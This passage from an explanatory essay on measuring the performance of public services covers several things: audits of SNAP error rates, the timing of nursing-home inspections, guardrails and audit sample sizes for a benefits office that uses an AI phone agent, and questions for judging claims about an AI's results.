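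In seven states that hired consultants, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before to the year after. The Food and Nutrition Service objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. But the fall was still 52% after adjusting for the national trend, and the auditors found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained it. Gil Harden, who signed the audit, later testified that "confidence cannot be placed" in the reported rate. His office recommended that federal staff or an unaffiliated third party review the cases instead, if the change was worth its cost.

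The timing of inspections matters too. US nursing homes don't know the exact date of their next inspection, but 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes make less effort just after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and that more patients die in those periods. They estimate that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. In their model, making the dates unpredictable would save about 89 more (10%) without extra inspections. But regulators would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week, because some homes would go longer between visits.

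The benefit in the nursing home model comes from better care between inspections, which can happen even if inspectors find no more problems when they arrive. The model is therefore compatible with a Danish trial which found that unannounced hospital inspections were no better than announced ones at detecting problems, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

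### Limiting the pressure and retiring the measure

The ministry can limit pressure on the director by keeping the bonus small, and pressure from the vendor's software by limiting its search. Thomas and Uminsky mention a proposal for software to choose at random among good options instead of always taking the highest scorer. In the earlier example of phone scripts, the top ten scores are all faulty, but a random choice from the top 100 would have a faulty score only one time in ten. With this method, the software will sometimes pass over the best script, and it is safe only if most of the options are harmless.

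Large payments tied to a number estimated from a sample also reward luck. From October 2027, US states with high SNAP error rates will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits. *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that several dozen states could owe millions of dollars, while nine have rates low enough to owe nothing. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that the bills will vary considerably from year to year by chance alone. The rule also gives states a stronger reason to underreport errors.

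A measure can stop tracking benefit even if nobody games it. *Evaluating for the long term* notes that a proxy that worked for older experiments on notifications can become outdated as the notifications change. When the ministry adopts a measure, it should therefore set an end date and decide what would show that the measure is failing, before anyone's bonus depends on keeping it. The evidence for such rules is indirect, but they have little downside, especially if the old and new measures overlap for a year.

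### A specification for the benefits office

The margins and dates below are choices that the ministry would have to defend.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Outcome | People entitled to housing support get the right amount in time to pay the rent |
| Main measure | Days to a correct resolution, reported as the median and as the share within 30 days |
| Clock | Starts when someone first dials, even if the line is engaged, and stops when the right payment or a correct refusal arrives |
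| Denominator | Everyone who calls about a claim, including people who hang up or speak only to the agent, with repeat callers counted once |
| Exclusions | None, and open cases stay in the figures as unresolved |
| Guardrail: appeals | Reversals rise by no more than 1 per 100 decisions |
| Guardrail: repeat calls | The share of people who call again about the same problem within 14 days rises by no more than 2 points |
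| Guardrail: disabled callers | Their share resolved within 30 days is no more than 5 points lower than among disabled callers sent to staff |
| Comparison | A random 10% of callers go straight to staff, and a few random offices have no agent |
| Audit | An outside body checks 400 random closed cases a year, plus samples of people who hung up or spoke only to the agent |
| Pressure | No bonus in the first year, then at most 2% of the director's pay, and the vendor picks scripts at random from the top tenth |
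| Retirement | After two years, or once the office's own accuracy figure exceeds the auditors' by more than 5 points in two successive audits |

The success rate depends heavily on who is in the denominator. Suppose 100 people call, and the office closes claims for 80 of them, 70 correctly. Ten more hang up and get no help. The last ten speak only to the agent, which gives four of them what they need. The office could truthfully report that it gets 87.5% of closed cases right, even though only 74 of the 100 callers got a correct result. To detect this gap, the audit has to include people without a closed case. Social Security's published average left out similar groups.

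Offices can game the guardrails too. An office could reduce reversals by making appeals harder, so auditors should also check refusals that nobody appealed. It could reduce repeat calls by cutting phone lines, which is why the ministry should count attempted calls from the phone company's records. A claimant who can't use a phone at all won't appear in either check, so the ministry should also ask disability groups who has stopped trying.

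### What 400 audited cases can detect

Suppose auditors find that the office resolved 87% of the 400 closed cases correctly. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

so the true rate probably lies between 83.7% and 90.3%. To detect a fall, the ministry has to compare two audits, and both contain luck. The table shows how often a second audit of 400 cases would find a statistically significant drop from 87%.

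| True rate a year later | Chance of detecting the drop |
|---|---|
| 84% | 23% |
| 82% | 50% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 77% | 96% |

The audits would almost certainly detect a ten-point fall but would probably miss a three-point one. In an office that closes 50,000 cases a year, a three-point fall means 1,500 more people get the wrong result. Each audit would need about 2,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If each case takes three hours at £24 an hour, the yearly cost rises from £28,800 to about £158,000, which may still be small compared with the harm from 1,500 wrong decisions.

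Small groups are harder to check. If 40 of the 400 cases involve disabled callers, the margin of error for that group is about ten points, so the ministry would need a separate, larger sample of those callers.

The 3.3-point margin of error covers only the chance variation in which cases the auditors draw. It doesn't cover missing files. If the auditors can't find the files for 40 of the 400 cases, and 87% of the rest are correct, the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 78% to 88%. The auditors should also examine every case equally closely, without knowing whether the AI agent handled it.

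### Problems that remain

Adding measures can make cheating harder. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including the quality of work and mentoring. But staff with seven criteria to satisfy may spread their effort thinly or spend more time on paperwork. More measures also give managers more chances to find an apparent improvement. If an AI system changes nothing and each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Naming a single main measure in advance reduces this risk.

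The ministry could instead keep staff uncertain about what it will reward. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employee who has two tasks and alone knows which is easier. If the employer announces how much each task pays, the employee concentrates too much on the easy one. If a random draw after the work is done decides which task pays more, a cautious employee works on both, just as students study the whole syllabus when they don't know what the exam will cover.

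Cautious people want higher pay for accepting this uncertainty. In the model, openness works better when employees don't mind risk much, or when the employer has little need for balanced effort. Secrecy also weakens accountability, since claimants can't object to a measure they don't know about and a director can't challenge an unfair score. A published lottery avoids most of this. The ministry could list ten topics that auditors might examine, draw three at random after the year ends, and publish the results.

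Some benefits also arrive after the decision is due. If the software contract comes up for renewal after six months, nobody will yet know how many callers kept their homes for a year, and many appeals will still be undecided. The ministry can renew for a short period, keep the holdback group running, and delay any bonus until the appeals are over. Early measures can help predict these outcomes, but *Evaluating for the long term* concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

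### The case for attaching no stakes

The simplest way to protect a measure is to attach no rewards or penalties to it. Staff then have less reason to hide errors, and managers can use those errors to improve training or fix the software. The food aid reviews were partly meant to work this way, until competition for bonuses gave states a reason to argue errors away. A panel of the US National Research Council warned in 1987 that state reviewers faced a conflict of interest, nearly 30 years before the inspector general found the same problem.

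A measure without consequences may change nothing, as with the early English ambulance target. Publishing a measure can also create pressure by itself, as it did for New York's surgeons.

A first year without stakes seems better for the benefits office. Its director can already see which calls go wrong, and the year would show how closely the office's own figures match the auditors'. If the figures match but the service doesn't improve, the ministry could add a small bonus tied to the audited result. If the figures differ even when nobody gains from inflating them, a bonus would probably widen the gap.

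### Questions to ask about someone else's claim

Anyone who has to judge a claim such as "our AI halved waiting times" can ask:

- What got better in people's lives, and how many steps is the measured result from that?
- When does the clock start and stop, and whom do the figures leave out?
- What would have happened without the AI, and how does anyone know?
- Did they choose this measure before they saw the results?
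- What might have got worse, and how large a harm could their study have missed?
- Who checked the records, and who pays the checkers?
- Who gains if the number rises, and could they raise it without helping anyone?
- How long did they follow people, and what could still change after that?
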